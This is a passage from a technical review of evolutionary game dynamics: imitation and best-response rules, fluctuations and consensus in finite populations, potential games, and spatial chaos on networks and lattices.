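The test is poorly suited to this question because it excludes populations of only anticoordination players, which include all the simplest cases of fluctuation. Populations of only coordination players pass, but they always settle anyway. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for mixtures, such as anticoordination players together with coordination players whose payoffs are high enough near each consensus.

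Aghaeeyan and Ramazi never relax this assumption. Their remark about generality concerns only ties, where agents may choose A, choose B or pick at random.

The assumption may not be necessary, though. Suppose A would earn the most when everyone uses B. Consensus on B is then an unstable resting point. From any state in which every type has users of both strategies, the share still moves in only one direction between crossings, so it comes to rest. Extending the proof this way seems feasible, but the paper doesn't contain such an extension.

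### The 100-agent example at larger sizes

The 100-agent example violates Assumption 2 when no one cooperates, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In that state, a type-4 agent would earn 0.956 per encounter by cooperating, while the best-paid defector earns 0.122. None of the papers works out what happens as this population grows, but the example's payoff lines are enough to determine it.

If every type grows by the same factor, the crossings stay at the same shares of the population, so the main crossing stays at 37.5% cooperators. As before, the share of cooperators can rise well above 37.5% only when all the type-3 agents cooperate at once.

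Close to the crossing, who switches doesn't depend on type, so in the long run the cooperators there are like a random draw from the population. The chance that they include every type-3 agent falls exponentially:

| Agents | Type-3 agents | Chance that all of them cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 300 | 15 | 1 in 4 million |
| 500 | 25 | 1 in 120 billion |

The number of turns per unit of time grows only in proportion to the population, so it can't make up for this. Climbs to 62.5% are even rarer because they also require every type-1 agent to cooperate.

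As the population grows, the excursions become rarer but not smaller. A typical one still reaches about 45.7% cooperators. The share rises without interruption because cooperation earns more throughout the climb and no cooperator has a reason to switch. The excursion from 37.5% and back takes about a third of a unit of time, or one turn for every three agents.

Whether the fluctuations vanish therefore depends on how one measures them. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023), an earlier paper on best-responders, defines the amplitude of a fluctuation set as the largest difference in the share of A between any two of its states. By this definition, the amplitude in the enlarged example stays at about 25 percentage points when the multiplier is odd. Every state between the two walls remains reachable, so the population will eventually visit all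 of them, but the proportion of time it spends away from 37.5% goes to zero as the population grows.

This would happen even if the population satisfied Assumption 2. Suppose one in every 18 type-2 agents instead has the matrix R = S = −10, T = −19 and P = 1. A defector with this matrix earns 1 per encounter when nobody cooperates, which is more than 0.956, so the population satisfies both assumptions. Between 37.5% and 62.5% cooperation, these agents earn far too little for anyone to copy them, so the walls stay where they were. The long-run theorem is consistent with this, since it concerns how much time the population spends near equilibria. But the conclusion that the amplitude goes to zero holds only if amplitude means the typical size of the swings, not their maximum possible size.

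When the multiplier is even, the outcome depends on what agents do in a tie. With 200 agents, for example, the main crossing falls on exactly 75 cooperators. If agents keep their strategies in a tie, as Fu and Ramazi assume, the population can settle there. If they choose cooperation, the number of cooperators alternates between 75 and 76.

The tie rules that Aghaeeyan and Ramazi cover don't include keeping one's current strategy, and this rule can make a difference however large the population is. The resting states with 15 cooperators, all of types 1 and 2, become resting states at 15% cooperation in every enlarged population, but the inclusion has no equilibrium at 15%. A large population whose members keep their strategies in ties can therefore settle, without fluctuating, at a level of cooperation that the inclusion doesn't predict.

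### Adding best-responders

Fluctuations also fade in large populations of best-responders. The 2023 paper covers mixtures of conformists and nonconformists. In its example, 40% of the population are nonconformists and the rest are conformists of five types. As the population grew from 30 to 3,840 agents, with 100 runs at each size, the gap between the highest and lowest long-run shares of A shrank and eventually closed.

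The proof is simpler for best-responders because the overall share of A determines what each of them will do. Imitators' choices also depend on which types are using each strategy.

In *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (February 2026), Aghaeeyan and Ramazi extended the result to populations containing all three kinds of agent. They again derived a differential inclusion and proved that its paths always reach equilibria. As the population grows, the proportion of time it spends near those equilibria approaches 1, though they note that a large population may still fluctuate perpetually.

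In one example, people in a community can sign up for a free flu shot and later cancel. Imitators make up 69% of the population, nonconformists 19% and conformists 12%, and nobody is signed up at the start. With 100 people, the share signed up keeps fluctuating. The fluctuations are smaller with 200 people and smaller still with 400, and they centre on 28.6%.

Two groups change direction when 28.6% of the population has signed up. One type of nonconformist wants the shot only up to that level, and the imitators change direction because the highest payoffs from signing up and from not signing up cross there. All the conformists and the other nonconformists, who make up 28% of the population, have signed up by then. The remaining 0.6% can be any mix of imitators and the first type of nonconformist. Each mix is an equilibrium, so the population has a continuous range of resting points with the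 same total number of sign-ups.

Unlike Assumption 2, this theorem doesn't require each consensus to favour the strategy in use, but it does require every imitator to have the same payoff matrix as some of the best-responders. This rules out populations made up only of imitators, so the theorem doesn't cover the 100-agent example either. It also rules out prisoner's dilemma players, because the best-responders must have thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, and a prisoner's dilemma player prefers B at every share.

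The proof also requires the payoff lines for A and B to be distinct. If the top payoffs from A and B were equal over a range of shares, the inclusion would allow the imitators any velocity in that range, including ones that make the share rise and fall forever. A real population would not necessarily behave that way, since its agents would still follow some rule for ties.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude from the flu example that large swings in real enrolment figures probably come from outside causes, such as outbreaks, policy changes or supply problems. They also suggest that such swings mean payoffs don't change linearly with the share of adopters. Their later theorem weakens this suggestion, because it shows that the fluctuations of highest-earner imitators still fade when payoffs are any polynomial function of the share. Outside causes remain a reasonable explanation, but another is that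 people don't observe and interact with everyone equally.

### Networks and additional strategies

Nobody in this line of work has proved a similar result for sparse networks, in which each agent has only a few neighbours. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave networks for future work. An agent with four neighbours compares five payoffs, its own included, however large the network is, so the random variation in what it observes doesn't average out as the population grows.

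The overall share of A may become steady even if some agents never settle. In a population made up of thousands of separate copies of the earlier five-agent network, one agent in five switches forever, but the total share of A hardly changes because these agents switch at different times. In a connected network, neighbouring regions can influence one another and may begin to switch together, and the theorems for well-mixed populations can't rule this out.

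Aghaeeyan and Ramazi note that the case of three or more strategies is also open. With two strategies, the proof relies on the share moving along a line, where a path can't return to an earlier point without reversing. With three strategies, the possible shares form a triangle, where a path can loop forever without reversing.

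## What changes when agents copy with a probability instead of always?

When agents copy with a probability, each strategy's share of a large well-mixed population changes smoothly, and in many games the shares approach a Nash equilibrium. If agents also have some chance of copying a lower earner, every finite population eventually reaches consensus, but this can take so long that nobody would observe it.

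*On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* (Zino, Como and Fagnani, 2018) presents a general model in which agents copy others with some probability rather than always. Unlike the models with several types, it gives all agents the same payoff function, so agents who use the same strategy earn the same amount.

### Random clocks and random contacts

Let $x_i$ be the share of agents using strategy i, and let $u_i(x)$ be what each of them earns when the shares are x. Each of the n agents has a clock that rings at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time. When an agent's clock rings, that agent contacts one other agent at random. If the first agent uses strategy i and the second uses j, the first copies j with probability $f_{ij}(x)$.

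The model allows any copying probabilities that meet two conditions:

- Copying is more likely towards the better-paid strategy: $f_{ij} > f_{ji}$ exactly when $u_j > u_i$, and the two are equal when the payoffs are equal.
- Every copying probability is above zero, so an agent may copy someone who earns less.

The Fermi rule meets both conditions. Proportional imitation meets only the first, because its agents never copy a lower earner.

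The rate at which agents switch from i to j follows directly. There are $n x_i$ agents using i, and their clocks ring $\lambda n x_i$ times per unit of time. A share $x_j$ of the contacts are with j-users, and a fraction $f_{ij}$ of those contacts lead to copying, so the rate is

$$\lambda\, n\, x_i\, x_j\, f_{ij}(x).$$

Each switch moves 1/n of the population. Adding the switches into strategy i and subtracting those out of it gives the mean dynamics, which describe the average motion of the shares:

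$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \lambda\, x_i \sum_j x_j\,\bigl(f_{ji}(x) - f_{ij}(x)\bigr).$$

The factor $x_i$ makes rare strategies spread slowly. Suppose 1% of agents use A, A earns more, and each clock rings once per unit of time. Under highest-earner imitation, everyone sees the top earner, so A's share initially rises at 99 percentage points per unit of time. With random contacts, only one contact in a hundred is with an A-user, so the initial rate is at most about one point.

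The velocity also doesn't jump where the payoffs of two strategies cross, because the difference $f_{ji} - f_{ij}$ shrinks to zero as the payoffs become equal. An ordinary differential equation can therefore replace the differential inclusion of the previous section.

### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose the copying probability is linear in the payoff gap:

$$f_{ij} = \frac12 + \frac{u_j - u_i}{2\Phi},$$

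where the constant Φ is larger than any possible gap. An agent then copies an equal earner half the time, a higher earner more often and a lower earner less often. Subtracting the two probabilities for a pair of strategies gives

$$f_{ji} - f_{ij} = \frac{u_i - u_j}{\Phi}.$$

Putting this into the mean dynamics, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\Phi}\, x_i \sum_j x_j\,(u_i - u_j) = \frac{\lambda}{\Phi}\, x_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

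where $\bar u$ is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator equation. The constant in front affects only the speed.

Proportional imitation leads to the same equation. One of the two probabilities becomes zero and the other becomes the whole payoff gap divided by Φ, so their difference is unchanged. An agent can also ignore its own payoff and copy with a probability that rises linearly with the other agent's payoff. All three rules produce the same average motion but different amounts of random switching. At an equilibrium where all strategies earn the same payoff, proportional imitators stop switching, while agents following the formula with ½ copy half of the agents they meet.

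*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) derives both the replicator equation and the noise around it from a rule of this last kind. The noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the population size, so a population 100 times as large strays about a tenth as far from the average path.

As an example, take an anticoordination game with R = 0, S = 7, T = 2 and P = 6. If a share x of the population uses A, A pays 7(1 − x) and B pays 2x + 6(1 − x), so A's lead is 1 − 3x. With λ = 1 and Φ = 2, the replicator equation is

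$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tfrac12\, x(1-x)(1-3x).$$

The share of A rises when it is below one third and falls when it is above. It slows as it approaches one third and doesn't overshoot, because agents revise one at a time. When many revise at once in large steps, the share can overshoot and even move chaotically.

### Why the shares settle in potential games

With two strategies, the mean dynamics cannot cycle. With three or more, the shares can settle or circulate. They settle in potential games, where a single function V of the shares captures every payoff difference:

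$$u_i(x) - u_j(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j}.$$

Moving a few agents from strategy j to strategy i raises V if i has the higher payoff and lowers V if i has the lower payoff. In congestion games, a standard example, agents choose among resources such as roads, and each road becomes less attractive as more agents use it.

The potential never falls along the mean dynamics. For each pair of strategies, the net flow of agents is towards the one that pays more, and such a move raises V. Adding up all pairs gives

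$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\,(f_{ji} - f_{ij})(u_i - u_j) \;\ge\; 0,$$

because the two brackets always have the same sign. The sum is zero only when all strategies in use pay the same. Since V cannot rise forever, the shares must approach such states.

Some of these states are not Nash equilibria, because a strategy that nobody uses might pay more. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, showed that the shares don't converge to such states if every strategy is in use at the start. Under the mean dynamics, no strategy in such a population disappears in finite time. If the shares come close to a state where the missing strategy would pay most, the few agents still using it put V above its value at that state. V never decreases, so the shares can't converge there and must approach the set of Nash equilibria.

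Every game with two players and two strategies has a potential. If x is the share of A, it is

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\bigl[(R-T)\,x^2 + (P-S)\,(1-x)^2\bigr].$$

Zino and colleagues give three examples:

| R, S, T, P | Game | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 8, 7 | Coordination | To A if more than 7/9 start on A, to B if fewer do |
| 0, 7, 2, 6 | Anticoordination | To one third on A |
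| 2, 0, 3, 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | To B |

The potential V can rise while the average payoff falls. In the coordination game, everyone earns 10 if all use A and 7 if all use B, but V is 1 when all use A and 3.5 when all use B. If 70% start on A, they earn 7 each while the B-users earn 7.7, so the population moves to B and the average payoff falls from 7.21 to 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, V rises from full cooperation, where everyone earns 2, to full defection, where everyone earns 1.

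Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, and its shares can circulate without settling.

### When agents mostly see their own community

People often learn mainly from others of their own age group, gender or social circle. Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, divided a very large population into communities of fixed size. How often two people meet depends on their communities, but everyone's payoff depends on how common each strategy is in the whole population. The network therefore determines whom agents can copy but, unlike in the earlier sections, not whom they play against.

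Como and colleagues proved that the population's overall shares approach the set of Nash equilibria if:

- influence between communities is mutual and equally strong in both directions (an undirected network);
- a chain of contacts connects any two communities;
- the game has a potential;
- every strategy is in use somewhere at the start;
- every Nash equilibrium uses all the strategies.

If there are finitely many equilibria, the shares converge to one of them. The proof adds one step to the earlier one. Influence is mutual, so i-users meet j-users exactly as often as j-users meet i-users. The net flow between the two strategies is therefore still towards the higher-earning one, and V still never falls.

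The last condition excludes coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, where some equilibria are consensus states. The condition is needed because Como and colleagues' more general theorem also allows the shares to approach certain states in which no one uses a strategy that would pay more. That theorem rules out such states when there are only two strategies, so the shares approach a Nash equilibrium in all the two-strategy games above.

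Whether two connected communities end up with the same mixture of choices depends on what agents do when payoffs are equal. Como and colleagues simulated a congestion game with three options, whose payoffs are −2, −4 and −6 times the share of the population using them. The only Nash equilibrium has shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which give every option a payoff of −12/11. One community had 70% of the population and the other 30%, and contacts between them were a fifth as intense as contacts within them. Under proportional imitation, the population as a whole reached the equilibrium, but the two communities kept different mixtures because agents stop copying once all payoffs are equal. Under a rule like Fermi's, agents kept copying equal earners, and both communities ended up with the same mixture.

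One-way influence can keep most of a population on a worse strategy. Suppose strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategy 0 always earns 0. Agents in one community, which makes up 70% of the population, all use strategy 0 and see only each other. Agents in the other community, the remaining 30%, see both communities and copy the better strategy twice as readily as the worse one. With the contact rates that Como and colleagues chose, the smaller community settles with 16% of the whole population on strategy 1 and 14% on strategy 0, so 84% of the population stays on strategy 0. If the smaller community's agents never copied lower earners, they would all move to strategy 1, but the larger community's agents would still never see it.

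One-way or unequal influence can also move a population away from a Nash equilibrium. In another example by Como and colleagues, two communities of equal size play an anticoordination game. One uses only strategy 1 and the other only strategy 0, so both strategies have the same payoff. But members of the first community observe the other community twice as often as members of the second do, so more agents switch from 1 to 0 than from 0 to 1, and the population leaves the equilibrium.

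### Every finite population ends in consensus

The mean dynamics describe a finite population well over any fixed period. The chance that the true shares differ from the predicted path by more than a given distance during that period falls exponentially as the population size n grows. This guarantee doesn't extend to periods that grow with n.

If every copying probability is above zero, a finite population must eventually reach consensus, even in a game where the mean dynamics lead to a stable mixture. Whenever two strategies are in use, there is some chance that a run of unlikely switches will eliminate one of them, and nobody can copy a strategy that has disappeared. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the same outcome for two populations, citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may check on them, each of which eventually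 settles on a single strategy.

The chance of copying a lower earner is essential here. If agents follow proportional imitation in the anticoordination example, only B-users switch when the share of A is below one third, and only A-users switch when it is above. The population therefore can't get more than one agent past the equilibrium. It either stays there or moves back and forth across it forever, like the highest-earner imitators in the differing game.

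Even when consensus is certain, it may be extremely slow. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) describes a population that moves quickly to the neighbourhood of the stable mixture, stays there for a very long time, and then leaves through a rare sequence of random events. The expected time to consensus and each strategy's chance of winning therefore don't depend on where the population started. According to *Fixation in large populations* (2014), finite and infinite models differ most when there is a stable mixture.

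### The exponential-time theorem

Zino and colleagues made this precise using evolutionarily stable states. A state x is evolutionarily stable if, whenever the population is in any nearby state y, agents distributed as in x would earn more on average than the population does:

$$\sum_i x_i\,u_i(y) > \sum_i y_i\,u_i(y).$$

(The paper prints the inequality with the opposite sign, but its description matches the version here.) With two strategies, whichever strategy is more common than in x earns less than the other. Every evolutionarily stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. In a potential game, the evolutionarily stable states are the isolated peaks of V.

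The theorem covers well-mixed populations that play a potential game under the two conditions on copying. It also assumes that:

- all strategies are in use at the start;
- none of their initial shares shrinks to zero as the population grows;
- V has finitely many critical points, such as peaks, troughs and saddles;
- no consensus is evolutionarily stable.

There are then positive constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ such that, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows,

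- the population takes at least $e^{C_1 n}$ units of time to reach consensus;
- up to time $e^{C_2 n}$, it spends all but a fraction $e^{-C_3 n}$ of its time close to evolutionarily stable states.

The proof compares switches that raise V with switches that lower it. Away from resting points, upward switches are more frequent by at least a fixed factor. Each switch changes V by an amount of order 1/n, so V can fall noticeably only if downward switches outnumber upward ones by a multiple of n. This is exponentially unlikely, as it is for a gambler with favourable odds to lose a large fortune. Near a trough or saddle of V, the odds are almost even, and chance moves the population away within a time of order n log n. It can't return, because that would require V to fall.

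The last assumption restricts the theorem to games in which agents gain from being in a minority, at least near each consensus. It excludes coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, where a population can reach an evolutionarily stable consensus quickly. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring found the same division for the Moran process, in which agents reproduce according to their payoffs and their offspring replace randomly chosen agents. One strategy takes over quickly if at least one consensus is evolutionarily stable, and exponentially slowly if the only stable state is a mixture.

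Their results also show why the probability of winning can be misleading on its own. In the slow case, a single newcomer's strategy can have a substantial chance of eventually taking over, however large the population, but the takeover takes exponentially long. Successful takeovers take the same time on average for either strategy, even if one is much more likely to succeed.

### Equilibria at one quarter and three quarters

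Zino and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two strategies. B always pays 9. If a share x of the population uses A, then A pays

$$u_A = 9 + (3-4x)(4x-1)^2.$$

A pays more than B when the share of agents playing A, x, is below ¾, except at x = ¼, where the two pay the same. Above ¾, B pays more. The Nash equilibria are x = ¼ and x = ¾, but only ¾ is evolutionarily stable. If x rises slightly above ¼, A still pays more, so x keeps rising.

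Under the mean dynamics, a population can settle at either equilibrium. If the share of A starts between 0 and ¼, it rises towards ¼ but never passes it, and if it starts between ¼ and 1, it approaches ¾.

In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 agents, Zino and colleagues found that the population stayed near ¼ only briefly and then moved on to ¾. They used the rule

$$f_{ij} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan(u_j - u_i).$$

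The payoff gap is tiny when the share is near ¼, so random switches soon move the share past ¼. Given the sizes of the gap and the noise, the delay should average about 60 units of time with 2,500 agents and about 130 with 25,000. It grows only with the cube root of the population.

Once near ¾, the population stayed there until the simulations ended. The payoffs can be used to estimate how long consensus would take. To get from ¾ to consensus on A, a quarter of the population must switch to A even though it earns less, and the odds against each step range from even at the start to 27 to 1 at the end. Multiplying these odds gives a wait that grows roughly as $e^{0.51n}$, so every ten extra agents make it about 150 times as long. With 2,500 agents, the number of time units has more than 500 digits. Consensus on B takes even longer, with a wait that grows roughly as $e^{0.59n}$.

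The population would therefore almost certainly reach consensus on A eventually, where everyone earns 0 instead of the 9 they earn at the mixed equilibrium. A single agent could still earn 9 by switching to B, but no B-user is left to copy. The population avoids this consensus for any realistic length of time only because it is large.

### When the equilibria form a line

If V doesn't have isolated peaks, chance can decide what kind of population results as well as when it reaches consensus. Nunn and colleagues studied hawk-dove, an anticoordination game in which two hawks fight over a resource, a hawk drives away a dove, and two doves share. They chose payoffs for which the Nash equilibrium is to play hawk half the time, and included three kinds of player: pure hawks, pure doves, and players who choose hawk or dove with equal probability.

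Whenever half of all moves in the population are hawk, hawks, doves and random players all earn the same. Many mixtures have this property, so the mean dynamics stop somewhere on a line of resting states. In a finite population, noise then moves the mixture slowly along the line. Eventually either the random players take over, or they disappear and leave equal numbers of hawks and doves, a mixture that is itself metastable.

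Nunn and colleagues showed that the random players' chance of winning levels off below 1 in a large population, where game theorists had argued that noise would almost always favour them. When all three kinds of player start in equal numbers, Nunn and colleagues' formula gives the random players a 51% chance, compared with 33% if the noise had no bias. Their simulations with a population of 2,000 agree with the formula.

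### Does the long wait survive on a network?

The exponential-time theorem assumes that everyone can contact everyone else. Zino and colleagues repeated the example with equilibria at ¼ and ¾ on two networks where agents could contact only their neighbours, though payoffs still depended on the shares in the whole population. One was a random graph of 5,000 agents, in which each pair had a 2% chance of being linked, so an agent had about 100 neighbours. The other was a square lattice of 5,041 agents.

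The runs looked much like those in the well-mixed population, with the share of A moving away from around ¼ and then staying near ¾. These are simulations of one game on two networks, not a proof. They are also weak evidence about games in which agents play only against their neighbours, because local clusters could then earn more or less than the rest of the population.

Consensus can come much sooner on networks with a few highly connected agents (hubs). *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2012) studies snowdrift on networks where the number of agents with k links is proportional to $k^{-\nu}$, so hubs are more common when ν is small. In a well-mixed population, the logarithm of the time to consensus grows in proportion to n. On a network with ν = 2.5, it grows only in proportion to the cube root of n. Making the population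 1,000 times as large therefore multiplies the logarithm by 1,000 in the well-mixed population but by only 10 on the network.

This happens because a chance switch at a hub influences many other agents, so randomness averages out less than it would if all agents had the same number of neighbors. The network behaves like a much smaller population. The time to consensus still grows faster than any power of n, but far more slowly than the theorem gives for well-mixed populations.

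Assaf and Mobilia derived these results with an approximation for games in which payoffs only weakly affect switching, and their simulations of 400 to 4,000 agents agree with it. Each update in their model starts with a random link between users of different strategies. One of the two agents replaces the other's strategy with its own at a rate that depends on its payoff, so agents don't compare payoffs the way imitators do. Assaf and Mobilia report similar results for several other update rules.

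### A consensus of free-riders

In the earlier best-shot game, where a player gains 1 if it or a neighbour contributes at a cost c, proportional imitators reach a bad consensus quickly. Contributors copy free-riding neighbours with probability c, the payoff gap, while free-riders never copy contributors. In Cimini's approximation, where a fraction q of the players revise in each round, the share ρ of contributors follows

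$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -q\,c\,\rho\,(1-\rho), \qquad \rho(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \bigl(\rho(0)^{-1} - 1\bigr)\,e^{cqt}}.$$

The simulations in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* used 10,000 players on random graphs and on networks with hubs, with c = ½, q = 1/10 and half the players contributing at the start. The results closely matched this formula. The formula implies that the share of contributors falls to 1% after about 92 rounds, and to one player in 10,000 after about 184. The time to consensus grows only with the logarithm of the population, because no random switches add contributors.

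The argument about individual links holds exactly on any connected network. While both strategies are in use, some contributor has a free-riding neighbour and may copy it, and the number of contributors can never rise. Unless everyone contributes at the start, the population must therefore end with no contributors, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

The convergence theorems for potential games don't rule this out, because they require payoffs to change continuously with the share of agents playing each strategy. In the best-shot game, a free-rider's payoff depends on its own neighbours rather than on these shares. Even in a well-mixed population, the payoff drops from 1 to 0 when the last contributor stops contributing.

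Best responders do much better. They contribute when no neighbour does and stop when one does, so they reach a Nash equilibrium in which everyone receives the benefit. On a random graph where players have ten neighbours on average, Cimini's equation puts the share of contributors at about 17%. With c = ½, the average payoff is then about 0.91, compared with 0.5 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. (Cimini's own approximation gives 0.77, because it treats neighbours' choices as independent and so leaves some free-riders without a contributor.)

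Occasionally copying lower earners doesn't prevent full defection. If a free-rider copies a contributing neighbour with probability ε, Cimini's equation leads to full defection when ε is less than c. If ε is greater than c, everyone ends up contributing, but agents are then more likely to copy a lower earner than a higher one. Full contribution is also not a Nash equilibrium, because any player with a neighbour could save the cost by free-riding.

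## How do network shape and the timing of updates produce cycles?

The timing of updates alone can determine whether imitators settle. If everyone in a well-mixed population copies the highest earner at the same time, they all adopt the same strategy after one step, barring ties. In the earlier differing game, the five agents never settle if they revise one at a time, but if they all revise together at the 3–2 split, they all adopt the less common strategy and keep it.

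On a sparse network, agents see different top earners, so they may not agree after one step. If they all revise at once and the copying rule is deterministic, each state fully determines the next. A network of n agents with two strategies has $2^n$ possible states, so it must eventually revisit one. From then on, it either stays in that state or repeats a cycle of states.

### A ring of five agents

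Five agents sit in a ring, and each plays snowdrift with its two neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.2 and P = 0, with C for cooperation and D for defection. All five copy the highest earner they can see, at the same time. Agent 3 starts as the only defector:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds: strategy | C | C | D | C | C |
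| Odd rounds: earnings | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Even rounds: strategy | C | D | D | D | C |
| Even rounds: earnings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In odd rounds, agents 2 and 4 see the lone defector earning 2.4 and copy it. The three defectors then lower one another's earnings, so agents 2 and 4 see cooperators earning 1.5 and switch back. The number of defectors alternates between 1 and 3 indefinitely.

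The same agents also fail to settle when they revise one at a time. After agent 2 copies the lone defector, the two defectors earn 1.2 each and both see a cooperator earning 1.5. Whichever defector revises first returns to cooperation, and the other becomes the lone defector. The number of defectors alternates between 1 and 2, and the lone defector's position wanders around the ring.

Simultaneous updating doesn't always create cycles. In a network of opponent-coordinating agents who keep their strategies in a tie, the earlier argument from the sorted list of earnings still works when any number of agents revise at once. In each round, the highest earner whose strategy another agent switches to can't switch, and neither can any neighbour on the same strategy, because each would have to copy someone who earns even more. That earner therefore gains at least one match and loses none. For the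 same reason, nobody next to a still higher earner switches, so those higher earnings stay the same. The list therefore moves up in dictionary order whenever agents switch, and the network settles.

Timing can still affect where such a network settles. In the earlier example of two groups of four whose border agents have swapped strategies, the network ends with five A-players or five B-players, depending on which border agent moves first. If both move at once, each returns to its own group's strategy, and the network settles with four of each.

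### Shifting patterns on a lattice

The best-known example of endless change under simultaneous copying is Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 model of the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, which May describes in *Necessity and Chance* (1995). Each site holds a cooperator or a defector, which plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. In the next round, every site takes the strategy of the highest scorer among these nine.

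Since P and S are both 0, defecting against a defector is no better than cooperating. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls this a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. May reports that making the dilemma strict with a small positive P doesn't change the results qualitatively.

The behaviour depends on b, the reward for exploiting a cooperator. Two comparisons explain the most interesting range:

- **Corners.** A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. The cooperator diagonally outside the corner can see other cooperators who earn 9, the maximum for a cooperator. It copies the defector if 5b > 9, so the block grows at its corners when b > 1.8.
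- **Straight edges.** A defector on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The cooperators opposite it earn 6, so the cooperators advance when b < 2.

When b is between 1.8 and 2, defectors spread from corners while cooperators advance along edges. Clusters of both kinds keep growing, colliding and breaking up, but the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from almost any starting pattern. In one run on a 400 × 400 lattice that began with 60% cooperators, the share stayed close to 0.318 after an initial adjustment.

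Nowak and May found an approximate formula for this share by starting with one defector in a field of cooperators. The defectors' territory after t rounds fits in a square of side 2t + 1. Whenever t is a power of 2, the square has a closed boundary of defectors. It then grows at the corners and erodes along the sides until t has doubled, when the boundary closes again. If s is the fraction of the way from one closed square to the next, cooperators hold roughly 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² of the territory. Averaging over s gives

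$$\int_0^1 \frac{4s(1-s)}{(1+s)^2}\,ds = 12\ln 2 - 8 \approx 0.318.$$

The calculation applies to the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector. May writes that he and Nowak don't know why it also works for irregular patterns.

A finite lattice must eventually repeat itself, but the number of possible states of a 99 × 99 lattice has almost 3,000 digits. Researchers call the patterns chaotic because small differences spread. To measure this spread, they run two copies that differ at a few sites and track the Hamming distance, the share of sites at which the copies later disagree. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, reran the lattice game on grids of up to 999 × 999 sites. The distance settled at a positive level in the regimes Nowak and May had called chaotic and fell to zero elsewhere.

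### Do the patterns depend on a common clock?

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that few social or biological systems have a clock that makes everyone act at once. They reran the game on a 99 × 99 lattice with one defector at the centre. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced the symmetrical pattern. When they let one player revise at a time, using up-to-date scores, every site was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that this happened whenever the lattice started with at least one defector.

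A long straight front between cooperators and defectors shows why timing matters. When b is between 1.8 and 2, every defector on the front earns less than 6 and sees a cooperator earning 6. If all these defectors revise together, the cooperators gain a whole row.

If only one defector switches to cooperation, the defectors on either side gain a cooperating neighbour, and their earnings rise from 3b to 4b, which is at least 7.2. The best-paid cooperators that the switching agent can see earn 7, so it defects again on its next turn. The cooperators' front therefore stalls, while defectors continue to spread from corners. When b is below 1.75, 4b is less than 7, so the agent keeps cooperating and the cooperators can advance one agent at a time.

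Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations of a wider family of models. They scattered the players at random, let any neighbour win a site with a probability that depended on its score, and replaced simultaneous updating with continuous updating. According to May's summary, cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of b. He concedes that the symmetrical "Persian carpets" disappear under any of these changes and have no direct biological significance. He also calls it extreme to insist that real interactions always take place in continuous time.

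The two sides mostly address different claims. Huberman and Glance showed that the intricate patterns, and the persistence of cooperation in the game they reran, depend on simultaneous updating. The reply defended the broader claim that cooperators can survive by clustering, which doesn't require those patterns. Some later accounts include only the objection. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024), for example, calls the patterns simple artefacts of simultaneous updating and describes the collapse into defection.

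In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), Christoph Hauert simulated two-strategy games and found that the long-run shares of strategies were almost the same under simultaneous and random updating. The copying rule mattered more, since noisier copying made results on the lattice closer to those in a well-mixed population.

Acting on old information can also help cooperators. When Huberman and Glance let players revise one at a time but gave them out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation in the long run. They caution that delayed updating doesn't reduce to simultaneous updating, although the latter also involves a kind of delay, because players respond to scores from before their neighbours' latest moves.

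### Which lattice games are chaotic?

*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, 2026) maps chaos in two-strategy games under simultaneous highest-earner imitation. Each player plays its four neighbours but not itself. R is fixed at 1 and P at 0, while S ranges from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, so the map includes prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt and harmony games.

The map combines two measurements. The Derrida slope is the average number of sites that differ after one round for each site that differed before, when the initial differences are rare. A slope above 1 means that small differences grow at first. The long-run Hamming distance shows whether the two copies continue to disagree. Together they give four regimes:

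| | Copies eventually agree | Copies continue to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences shrink at first | Order | Subcritical chaos |
| Small differences grow at first | Transient chaos | Sustained chaos |

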